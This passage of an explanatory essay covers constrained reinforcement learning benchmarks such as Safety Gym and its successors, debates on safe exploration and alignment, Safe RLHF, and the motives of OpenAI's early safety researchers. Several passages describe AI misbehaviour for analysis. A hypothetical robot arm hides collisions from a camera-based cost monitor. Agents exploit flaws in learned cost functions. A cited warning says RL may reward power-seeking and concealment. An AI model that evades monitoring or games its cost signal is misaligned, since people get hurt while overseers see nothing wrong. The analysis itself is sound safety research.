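Results differed greatly between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with Point and 0.374 with Car, but only 0.054 with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 with Doggo. Both had low violations with Doggo because the robot barely moved and so seldom ran into anything. CPO earned 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignored the cost function.

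Ordinary RL could teach Doggo to walk, and the Lagrangian methods could steer Point around obstacles, but none of the constrained algorithms could teach Doggo to walk while avoiding obstacles. A likely reason is that a robot has to stumble before it can walk well, and in a cluttered arena the penalty discourages stumbling. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation. They concluded that the problem needed better algorithms.

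### Steadier penalties

During training, the Lagrangian methods' costs often swung above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel traced this to the penalty's update rule, which reacts late and then overshoots in both directions (*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, 2020).

Engineers had long known this kind of swing from control theory. The ordinary rule adds up all past violations, which they call *integral* control. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to get *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control, a very common technique for keeping machines at a set value:

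ν = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here ν is the penalty and Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of Δ and can't fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The PID penalty rises faster than the ordinary one when the cost jumps, and falls faster afterwards. If the limit is again 25, the penalty is 0.5 and the cost has just risen from 40 to 60, the ordinary rule with K_I at 0.01 raises the penalty to 0.85. With K_P at 0.02 and K_D at 0.05, the PID rule adds a proportional term of 0.02 × 35, or 0.70, and a derivative term of 0.05 × 20, or 1.00, which brings the penalty to 2.55. If the cost then falls to 10, the PID penalty drops to 0.40, compared with 0.70 under the ordinary rule.

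Stooke and colleagues measured violations by adding up the excess over the limit throughout training. Unlike the cost rate, this total distinguishes a robot whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 from one whose cost stays at 25. They tested four environments, which together covered all three robots, and in each one the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of K_I values. Raising K_I alone also stopped the swings, but it made the penalty jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. In a Doggo environment, the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

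Their Doggo results don't reverse the 2019 failure, because they used looser limits. The limit was 50 unsafe steps per episode in one Doggo environment and between 50 and 200 in the other, where the highest limit allows the robot to be unsafe for a fifth of the time.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the average costs were 13.72 for PID and 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but the worst 1 percent of episodes had costs of at least 83 and 64 respectively. The paper's own method, which aims to keep individual episodes safe instead of only the average, had no cost in at least 99 percent of episodes and earned nearly as much reward. For a robot working near people, the cost of the worst episodes may matter more than the average that Safety Gym reports.

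### Successors to Safety Gym

By 2022 Safety Gym was one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). But OpenAI has archived the code, which was last changed in April 2023, and expects to make no further updates. Safety Gym is also difficult to install because it depends on a software package that has had no support since 2021.

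Researchers elsewhere built replacements. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare RL with traditional control engineering, so it can also disturb a robot's sensors and controls. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* collected tasks from recent papers in one code base but excluded safe exploration during training. It therefore mainly tests whether a policy is safe after training, which is an easier requirement.

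The closest successor was *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University. It kept Point, Car and Doggo and added more robots, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which the robot relies on a camera. The team also wrote new versions of 16 algorithms, which provided a check on the 2019 result.

With OpenAI's code, CPO's cost on four Point and Car tasks was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit. With their own code, it was 1.1 to 1.8 times the limit, though the reward was usually lower too. So OpenAI's code accounted for some of the excess cost, but CPO still exceeded the limit on all four tasks. On six simpler tasks, in which a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, their version of CPO met every limit.

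Ji and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 of them, the PID method on 9, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 8 each. The tasks are not identical to those of 2019, but the results make the case against CPO look weaker. PPO-Lagrangian was more reliable than CPO at the end of training, but TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the better averages in 2019, was not. PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely than CPO's during training.

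Doggo remained difficult. On its Goal task, CPO did best among the algorithms that met the limit, with 30 percent of PPO's return. On its Button task, no algorithm that met the limit earned more than 2 percent of PPO's return.

In *GUARD* (2023), Zhao, Sun and colleagues criticized Safety Gym for having no drones or robot arms and for simulating collisions too crudely. Their benchmark, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and based partly on Safety Gym's code, added these robots and tasks such as chasing and defending. They also found Safety-Gymnasium's robots and constraints too limited for tasks that involve walking and other movement. *GUARD* appeared in a journal in March 2024.

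In 2026 OpenAI still listed Safety Gym as archived. The Ecosyste.ms software directory lists Bullet-Safety-Gym as archived too, and directs users to Safety-Gymnasium as an actively maintained alternative. But in June 2026, users still had to download Safety-Gymnasium's newest versions by hand, according to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, and it did not support Python 3.11, released in 2022, so maintenance seems to be slow even there. Ji and colleagues cautioned that results from these benchmarks, which are mostly simulations, might not carry over to complex real-world uses.

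## Do constraints help with alignment or only move the problem?

Safety Gym's designers wrote the cost function for every task, and the algorithms took it as given. Ray and colleagues expected alignment researchers to object that constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because someone still has to specify a reward, and usually a cost function too, and a mistake in either can make the agent unsafe. They answered this objection in the Safety Gym paper.

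In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the source of their definition of alignment, Jan Leike and others wrote that an agent has to understand its user's intentions and then achieve them robustly. A constraint may help an agent keep to those intentions robustly, but the agent can't learn from it what the user intends unless someone has already put that into the cost function.

### When the cost function is wrong

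Suppose the widget arm works next to people, and its designer follows the Safety Gym pattern of one unit of cost per unsafe step. Each step in which the arm touches someone adds a cost of 1, with a limit of 5 per episode. A hard blow may last only one step, so the arm could hit five people in an episode and stay within the limit. Resting lightly against someone's sleeve for 20 steps would add a cost of 20 and exceed the limit.

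A cost function can also miss harm entirely. Suppose a camera records blows on only one side of the bench, and the limit is one recorded blow per hour. The arm could work in any of these ways:

| Way of working | Widgets per hour | Blows per hour | Recorded blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and careful | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, in view of the camera | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast, out of view | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the arm learns to work fast in view of the camera, and the engineers can see that something is wrong. With the constraint, it learns to work fast out of view, because that earns more reward than the other option within the limit. People get hit just as often, but the recorded cost is zero. A better algorithm would only find this solution more reliably. A large penalty for each recorded blow would have the same effect, so the constraint is neither better nor worse here.

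Ray and colleagues acknowledged that hand-written specifications may omit some unsafe behaviours and accidentally encourage others. They described a "mainstream" line of safety research that tries to avoid such specifications by using data from people, with methods such as learning from preferences, iterated amplification and debate. Amodei, one of Ray's co-authors, had worked on all three, so the objection they were answering drew partly on his own work.

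### The reply

Ray and colleagues argued that constraints are compatible with learning from people, because a network that can learn a reward from human comparisons can learn a cost in the same way. People would watch two clips and pick the more dangerous one instead of the better one. This part of their reply is hard to dispute, since the 2017 method works the same way whatever question people answer.

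Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale, a complication they did not discuss. This is harmless for a reward but not for a cost with a limit. Adding 10 to the predicted cost of every clip would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, but a policy with a true cost of 20 would appear to exceed a limit of 25. People therefore also have to say which behaviour is safe enough.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the rest of the reply was conjecture. They thought constraints might make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents might meet the requirements more robustly. A learning algorithm that exploits the known structure of a problem has fewer solutions to search, so it usually needs fewer examples, and they regarded the split between "do"s and "don't"s as this kind of structure. They also pointed out that a reward for assembling widgets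 provides little information about how to assemble "doodads", while a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs.

They had no experiments to support these conjectures. Safety Gym's costs were all hand-written, so its results could not show whether people's judgments would produce good costs or whether a learned cost would work on a second task.

The argument about transfer is plausible for a rule as simple as not hitting anyone, but weaker for other rules. Ray and colleagues mention surgical robots as one application, and a factory rule against breaking skin would stop a surgical robot from working. They raise a similar objection to Moldovan and Abbeel's approach, that a ban on irreversible actions excludes good ones as well as bad ones. A prohibition broad enough to cover every task will probably forbid something that one of the tasks requires.

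A learned cost function may also fail to capture the rule people intended. Suppose the rule is not to hit people, but everyone in the training clips wears an orange vest. The network may learn that touching orange vests is bad, and it would then fail to penalize hitting a visitor in a grey coat.

### Hubinger and Shah on safe exploration

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about safe exploration within two months of Safety Gym's release. MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists his post "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility", where corrigibility is, roughly, an agent's openness to correction. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes a second post, "Exploring Safe Exploration", as a clarification of the first.

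In *Exploring Safe Exploration*, Hubinger borrowed a distinction from Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research. *Within-episode exploration* gathers information that the agent can use straight away. For example, the widget arm might lift a part slightly to feel its weight before moving it quickly. *Across-episode exploration* gathers information for later training. The arm might try an awkward new grip and drop the part, which loses reward now but gives the training algorithm data on what doesn't work.

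An agent that learns to maximize its reward in each episode has a reason to explore within the episode, but not to sacrifice reward for the sake of later episodes. Designers have to build in this second kind of exploration, for instance by adding random actions. Hubinger thought that safe exploration should mean making it less damaging. He considered this most important for systems that learn while in use, where collecting data on car crashes could mean crashing a real car.

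Constraints fit awkwardly into this definition. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger said he would generally treat them "as just being part of the base objective, only specified slightly differently". The *base objective* is whatever the training process rewards, so he regarded constrained RL mainly as a tool for *outer alignment*, the problem of making the training objective match what people want. He thought it also helped with safe exploration where it limited exploration across episodes.

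*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had placed safe exploration among the failures that can happen even with the right objective. Hubinger's classification instead treats constraints as part of the objective. This makes them more relevant to alignment than their critics allowed, but it also supports the objection that they only move the problem, because a constraint can then be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the objective.

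The mathematics of the Lagrangian method is mostly on his side. Once training has settled on a penalty ν, the best policy is one that maximizes

J(π) − ν J_C(π)

because the limit d is a constant and doesn't affect which policy comes out best. This is ordinary RL with a penalty of ν per unit of cost. For the self-driving car with a $10 fare, a limit of one collision a month and a fine of $600 per collision both lead to careful driving. Leaving aside cases in which the best solution alternates between policies, a designer who somehow knew the right fine could get the same finished policy without a constraint.

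Ray and colleagues cited the "reward hypothesis", the idea that reward functions can describe any goal, to show that a cost function could express many kinds of limit. But if the hypothesis is true, a single reward function could express those limits too, so the case for constraints must rest on their considerable practical advantages over a fixed penalty.

Shah understood Safety Gym in much the same way. He thought its designers wanted to specify objectives as rewards plus constraints because the right trade-off between the two is hard to find. He saw their proposal to count violations throughout training as a separate idea.

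Shah disagreed with Hubinger about terminology. Machine-learning researchers already used "safe exploration" to mean that an agent doesn't make mistakes, even by accident, and Shah thought alignment researchers should not give the phrase a second meaning. The existing definition makes sense for a self-driving car that has to learn without a single collision, because an engineer knows what a collision is and can guide training accordingly. Shah agreed with Hubinger that it does not make sense for powerful AI systems, since it depends on the judgment of an engineer outside the system. This suggests that constraints, too, are less useful for the hardest alignment problems, where people can't already say what counts as harm.

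Hubinger also doubted that "accident" had a clear meaning. To the engineer, an accident is any unintended failure, but to the agent it is a failure to achieve its own goal, and avoiding that kind only requires being capable. A robot arm that had learned the goal of hitting people, and always succeeded, would have no accidents in the second sense.

### When the learned goal is wrong

Hubinger was more concerned about agents that learn the wrong goal even though the reward is right. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, and learns to go to the arrow. In a larger maze, where the arrow is somewhere else, it may explore well enough to find the arrow quickly. But it has no reason to try both the arrow and the exit to find out which one people wanted. Hubinger called exploring to reach a goal better *capability exploration*, and exploring to find out which goal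 is the right one *objective exploration*.

The widget arm could fail like this even with a perfect cost function. Suppose the cost function registers contact with any person, but all the workers wear orange vests during training and the policy learns to avoid orange vests. The cost stays at zero, and nothing in the data distinguishes this policy from one that avoids people. The cost function detects the error only when the arm hits a visitor without a vest. The arm can then learn from the collision if it is still training, but only after someone has been hurt.

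More recently, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues argued in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that AI safety researchers still pay too little attention to how exploration during RL shapes a system's motivations.

Hubinger also asked whether constraints were the right way to restrain exploration, or whether an agent should instead be uncertain about what people want. Such an agent might be cautious without any separate limit. For example, suppose opening an unlabelled valve would usually be worth 5 but might be a disaster worth −1,000. If the agent assigns a disaster a probability of 10 percent, the expected value of opening the valve is 4.5 − 100, or −95.5, so it leaves the valve closed. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected value is about 4, so it opens the valve.

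Shah answered that an agent with the right uncertainty should just do whatever looks best to it. Hubinger replied that getting the uncertainty right could be quite difficult. The valve example illustrates this difficulty, because the agent's caution depends entirely on a probability that someone has to get roughly right before anything goes wrong. A limit on opening valves would be cruder, but it wouldn't depend on this estimate.

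### A reply from a Safety Gym researcher

A commenter called Aray (presumably Alex Ray), who mentioned having worked on Safety Gym, largely agreed with Hubinger and wasn't attached to particular definitions. But Aray expected the division of training into episodes to become obsolete, because people learn without episodes. Exploration within and across episodes would then merge, and "safe exploration" would be a reasonable name for both. Hubinger accepted that he might have made too much of the distinction, but he still wanted to separate exploration that is rewarded in training from exploration that isn't.

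Aray also predicted a smooth range between what people want and what they don't, with no sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm crashing into a table is an accident, but engineers would also rather avoid a movement that wears out the joints slightly faster than another, even though that isn't an accident.

This is hard to reconcile with the Safety Gym paper's neat split between "do"s and "don't"s. A factory can set a sensible limit on crashes, but wear on the arm has no obvious acceptable level, because a little more may be worthwhile if the arm builds many more widgets. A penalty within the reward suits that kind of trade-off better than a fixed limit. Aray called these predictions weakly held, and they don't affect the case for limits on serious harms.

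Aray repeated a joke about the state of the methods, that agents learn not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. OpenAI had announced Safety Gym hoping for a car that could "learn to avoid accidents without actually having to experience them", but the algorithms in the benchmark couldn't do this. Aray thought that, for the moment, anything that let agents learn from less experience would probably also make exploration safer.

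### Learning costs from people

People can judge dangerous behaviour before it happens. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a paper by Leike and others, people gave feedback on imagined behaviour so that the agent could learn to avoid traps in its environment without first falling into them.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined human feedback with constrained RL more directly in *Safe RLHF*. They were from the Peking University group that built Safety-Gymnasium, but worked with a language model instead of a robot. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels to train a cost model.

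The safety labels solved the problem of the missing zero. Training pushed the cost C of an unsafe reply above zero and that of a safe reply below zero, using the formula

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

Under this formula, a reply with a cost of 2 has an 88 percent probability of being unsafe, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12 percent probability. Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to maximize the predicted reward while keeping its average predicted cost below a limit, which they enforced with the Lagrangian method.

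Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the process three times, collecting new data each time. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent, and evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. When they instead subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and intermediate weights did worse than a weight that changed during training.

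This confirms that people's judgments can supply a usable cost function. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately than when they had to combine them in one choice, which gives some support to the conjecture that separate instructions are easier to learn from. Part of the benefit may therefore come from asking people clearer questions. These results don't show that a constraint is always the best way to use the answers.

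*Safe RLHF* kept the weakness of limiting the average cost. If nine replies have a cost of −2 each and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which is within a limit of zero. The nine harmless replies offset the tenth, which is very likely harmful, but they don't help the person who receives it.

The original objection still applies to the work of Dai and colleagues, which moved the problem from the cost function to the labelling instructions. They gave the crowdworkers a list of 14 categories of harm, so researchers still had to decide what counted. Moving the problem was useful, because a crowdworker can recognise a harmful reply that no programmer thought to describe, and the network can learn from thousands of such judgments. It helps much less when the people judging can't see the harm, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

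An agent can also exploit errors in a learned cost function. Just as agents find behaviour that a reward model overrates, an agent constrained by a learned cost function will tend to find harmful behaviour to which the function assigns too low a cost. Ray and colleagues did not address this in their reply.

One response is to make the cost function err on the side of caution. On a project page, the researcher Ami Beuret describes two ways to do this. One learns a conservative set of safe behaviour from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The other learns a conservative cost from pairwise comparisons and needs no unsafe examples, which matters if producing one would break a robot. A cautious cost function will also make the agent avoid some safe behaviour, as happened under Moldovan and Abbeel's stricter condition.

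The conjecture about transfer has been tested less. In a text-based navigation game, agents that inferred their constraints from good and bad examples, and expressed them as sentences in ordinary language, committed fewer violations after the danger zones changed. This is a favourable case for transfer, because a sentence such as "stay away from the lava" still applies when the lava moves. Moving a danger zone is also a much smaller change than giving a factory robot a different job.

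### From simulators to the real world

Ray and colleagues expected safe exploration to become more important. Most RL successes had depended on simulators, but the researchers predicted that training would move directly into the real world where simulators were too hard to build. Their main examples were very complex systems and interactions between AI and people. Several of the dangers they listed did not involve robots. For example, a question-answering system might give false information about a medical emergency, and a recommender system might show people extremist content.

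Training with human feedback avoided part of this problem. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 in 2019, a reward model stood in for the human reader during most of the training. Hired labellers read some of the output but the public read none, so the sign error that produced a night of sexually explicit text did little harm. A reward model is a very limited simulation of a person, but it was enough to keep much of the trial and error away from real users. The forecast did not account for this, although Amodei had worked on both projects.

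Beuret's approach does something similar for a robot's surroundings. The agent learns a model of its world and practises in imagined situations, with few real interactions. Imagined practice does no physical harm, but the agent's safety afterwards depends on how accurate the model is.

The forecast looks stronger for software agents. In 2019, OpenAI mentioned "internet-based tasks" alongside robotics, and AI developers now train language models to run code and use web browsers. Some of this training can take place in a sealed copy of a computer system, but if the training environment is connected to the live internet, the agent's actions can affect people who aren't involved in the training.

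An agent learning to repair software might overload a small company's server. If it did this while trying commands more or less at random, the case would closely fit the 2019 description of safe exploration, since the agent would have caused real harm because it was still learning. But Safety Gym's methods would be hard to apply. The simulator records every unsafe step, whereas a training system has no sensor on a stranger's server. A limit on average cost would also be unsuitable, because the company hasn't agreed to tolerate any failures.

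The case is different if the agent has learned that information on the server raises its score. Reaching the server is then part of its policy, so reducing random exploration wouldn't prevent it. This is closer to reward hacking. A constraint could still help, but only if its designer had thought in advance to include harm to outside systems in the cost function.

The term "safe exploration" doesn't cover harm during testing if the agent has stopped learning. Ray and colleagues still wanted the constraints to hold both during training and at test time. Their benchmark measured this in arenas like those used for training, so it gives little indication of what an agent would do with access to systems it had never encountered.

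For harms that must not happen even once, some other methods that Ray and colleagues cited are more suitable than a limit on average cost. In one, a person watches the agent and overrides unsafe actions before they take effect. In others, a program corrects unsafe actions just before the agent takes them. The agent doesn't have to cause the harm to learn from it, but the person or program still has to recognise the dangerous action in time.

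## The view that existential-risk concern founded the team

One view is that the leaders of OpenAI's safety team were already worried about existential risk and took up mainstream RL because it let them study the problem in existing systems. On this view, safe exploration became part of an alignment project that was already under way. The evidence is mainly what Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving have said about their own reasons, and it is strongest for Christiano.

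### Christiano before and after OpenAI

Christiano was judging AI research by its effect on existential risk before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, while still a doctoral student, he spoke to a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation investigating the risks of AI. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), he thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for advanced AI but could also help people deal with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He also thought that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field, even if some of its money sped up AI, because the funder might make the field more safety-oriented. A safety researcher could use the same argument for joining a laboratory trying to build advanced AI,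 as Christiano later did.

These notes are the funder's summary, but there is also a document in his own words. In August 2017 Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered independent researchers about $120,000 for that year, at $10,000 per month of full-time work. He wanted projects that would advance alignment more than they advanced AI in general. He also limited the funding to existential risk from AI having "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory", as opposed to short-term problems. He mentioned a first round of grants "last October", presumably October 2016, when he was an intern at OpenAI. (A list at the end of the document dates that round to October 2017, which is later than the document itself.)

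The grants were not connected with OpenAI, but some of their topics overlapped with its research. Christiano listed 20 research directions that interested him. One was amplification, which he and Amodei published on the following year. Another was how few reward labels an RL system can learn from, a central question in the 2017 experiments on human preferences. So OpenAI paid him to study at least some of the topics he wanted others to study because of existential risk. He has since written that he worked on human feedback partly so that the harder problems beyond it could be tackled. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

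Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. That December, Filan (2021) interviewed him about how advanced AI could pose an existential risk. In September 2026 he returned as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. The foundation gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

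A day after joining, Christiano published a statement warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Raj (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano feared that AI systems would soon fully automate AI research, with each generation then building a better one. He also warned that RL could reward agents for seeking power and hiding their actions. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and thought that most people could die as a result. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

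In 2026 he described a harm close to the one he had named in his 2017 call for proposals, an irreversible change that nobody intended. He seems to have changed his estimate of how soon it might happen, since he wrote that he "now" believed in a meaningful near-term risk. Together with the notes from 2015, the 2026 statement makes it very unlikely that his interest was a passing one, though it can't establish why he joined OpenAI ten years earlier.

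### Amodei on speech recognizers and extinction

Amodei traced his interest in safety to ordinary engineering failures. In August 2016, a few weeks after joining OpenAI, he discussed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on a Future of Life Institute podcast introduced by Conn (2016, *Transcript*). He recalled speech recognizers that failed on unfamiliar speech and a Google photo-labelling system that had tagged Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, and thought that more could go wrong once learning systems controlled physical things, such as a data centre's power supply.

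But he had also been reading Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher, and found their work on smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking. As an adviser to Open Philanthropy, he had sat on the panel that reviewed proposals for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants on AI safety. So he knew the long-term arguments before he wrote about cleaning robots in the paper. He told his interviewer he thought that if an AI system more powerful than people had the problems the paper described, the result would be something like Bostrom's scenarios.

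Amodei was more direct in July 2017, when he and Wiblin discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI could not destroy humanity if its developers handled safety badly enough. He rejected the view, which he attributed to people at MIRI, that this was the likely outcome. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

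Amodei's belief in the risk does not show that he chose safety research because of it. The best evidence about his reasons comes from a conversation in the same month with jefftk, a blogger who was investigating the risks of superintelligence. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) asked why anyone needed to do this work for altruistic reasons, since companies also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to do too little of it.

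He also explained why his team worked on goals. An intelligent system has to predict its surroundings, act on its predictions, and pursue complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because a programmer can specify the goal of a game such as Go in a few lines. If AGI came soon, perhaps through scaling up existing methods, people might have to give it complex goals with almost no practice. He presented the 2017 paper on human preferences as a step towards getting that practice early. This meets the standard for existential-risk motivation, since he took the possibility of extinction seriously and chose work that he thought would make AGI less dangerous, but it doesn't show that reducing this risk was his main reason.

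### Belief and tactics in the near-term framing

The team's papers show little concern about existential risk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that it was unnecessary to invoke extreme scenarios. The Safety Gym paper used examples such as factory robots and bad medical advice. The debate paper was more open about the dangers of very capable systems, but the researchers mostly argued from accidents that an engineer could imagine within a few years. This is the main evidence against the view that the team was founded out of fear of extinction, though the researchers may have had other reasons to write that way.

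In the 2016 interview, Amodei described his difference with the existing AI safety community as "more tactical". He was talking about how to do research, though out of context the phrase could suggest that he was hiding his real concern behind reassuring examples. He wanted to test whether a system had a suspected problem, find out which part of the suspicion was right, and then try again. He told Wiblin that nobody could study AGI directly because nobody could build it yet, and that he was suspicious of safety work without this kind of feedback because people fool themselves so easily.

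He even accepted that his work might turn out to have nothing to do with AGI. In that case, he said, he would have done some useful machine learning, and safety research would have had to wait anyway. Someone using near-term problems only as a cover would probably have been less relaxed about this.

He did think about his audience as well. He thought machine-learning researchers largely took AI safety to be about malevolent machines attacking their creators, or worried that talking about it would feed such fears. He wanted to show them that they could do safety research, including research that ultimately pointed towards AGI, without playing on these fears. He thought it important not to mention AGI with "every other word". He was also pleased with the paper's reception. Newspapers had described Google as practical about AI, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised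 the authors for asking the right questions.

Amodei seems to have chosen near-term problems because he believed that research needed experiments, and to have kept talk of AGI to a minimum partly because of how his colleagues would react. His interviews with the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours support the first reason. The institute is concerned with large-scale risks, and 80,000 Hours was encouraging its readers to work on AI safety, so he had little reason to play down existential risk to either, yet he told both that he preferred problems he could test. However, interviewers who cared about the long term may have drawn out concerns that he would not have raised elsewhere. He also told the Future of Life Institute that he and his five co-authors on "Concrete Problems" had the same general perspective, but this is only his description of the other five.

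### Irving's different route

Geoffrey Irving's earlier work was further from AI safety. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he has a Stanford doctorate in computer science, had worked on computational physics and software for animated films, and has a screen credit on *WALL·E*. At Google Brain he co-led a project that used neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. He joined OpenAI in mid-2017, so he may have been the third safety researcher Amodei was expecting that July. There he led the Reflection Team and was first author of the debate paper.

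In comments on an online forum years later, Irving recalled that he began thinking about safety in detail when he began working on it with other people. He learned a great deal from them, and he had not held views of his own for long before he had spent months talking to Christiano. He mostly brought a different set of tools, especially a feel for numerical algorithms and how they behave when they contain small errors.

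Irving's case only partly fits the existential-risk view. Unlike Christiano, he arrived without a settled position and seems to have formed one while working with people who already had theirs. His case does suggest that concern about advanced AI could spread within the group, at least to a new colleague who was open to it.

His later career shows that the concern lasted. When he left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, he explained on its website that he feared safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that it isn't easy for laboratories to put safety above economic pressures even if they want to. By August 2026, when Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he was chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation he had co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. None of these statements explains why he joined OpenAI in 2017.

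### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. The grant's stated purpose was to reduce potential risks from advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy treated as one of several global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the money as less important than the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do.

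Open Philanthropy's reasoning resembles what Christiano had told it in 2015. It thought that leading AI laboratories would be essential for creating an environment in which people could do technical safety work well. If someone built transformative AI within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to influence the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger offer.

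Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties connect both researchers to people who were funding efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They also make the grant weaker independent evidence. Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" with it, and relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations most worth getting involved with. It did not name those advisers.

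The grant also came eight months after Amodei joined OpenAI, so it can't have led to the safety team's founding. It was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman thought OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely than not working largely on problems with little relevance to superintelligence. He worried that presenting such work as a path to safety would draw money and attention away from groups such as MIRI. A funder's fear of catastrophe is a reason to expect some safety research from OpenAI, but it isn't evidence of every researcher's motives.

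### Long-term safety in the 2018 Charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed itself to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to adopt that research. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The commitment would typically apply once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

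The charter mentions neither extinction nor existential risk, but its promise to help a competitor win makes little sense unless the danger from a careless race is much worse than losing. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told TNW (2018) that the organisation had built its safety, capabilities and policy teams from scratch over the previous two years, and that all three had contributed to its thinking. The charter may therefore reflect the safety team's views as much as it explains why the team exists.

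OpenAI also described the same work in milder terms. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives that month, Clark (2018) described AI safety as essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. A researcher could accept this description whether their concern was human extinction or the reliability of a robot arm.

### Amodei's move to directing research

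Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he wanted to stay at OpenAI, work on safety, and keep doing research until someone built AGI. That November, TWIML's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) still listed him as team lead for safety research. He reportedly became director of research in 2018 and later vice president. When he left at the end of 2020, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction with Sutskever. The announcement does not give the date he changed jobs.

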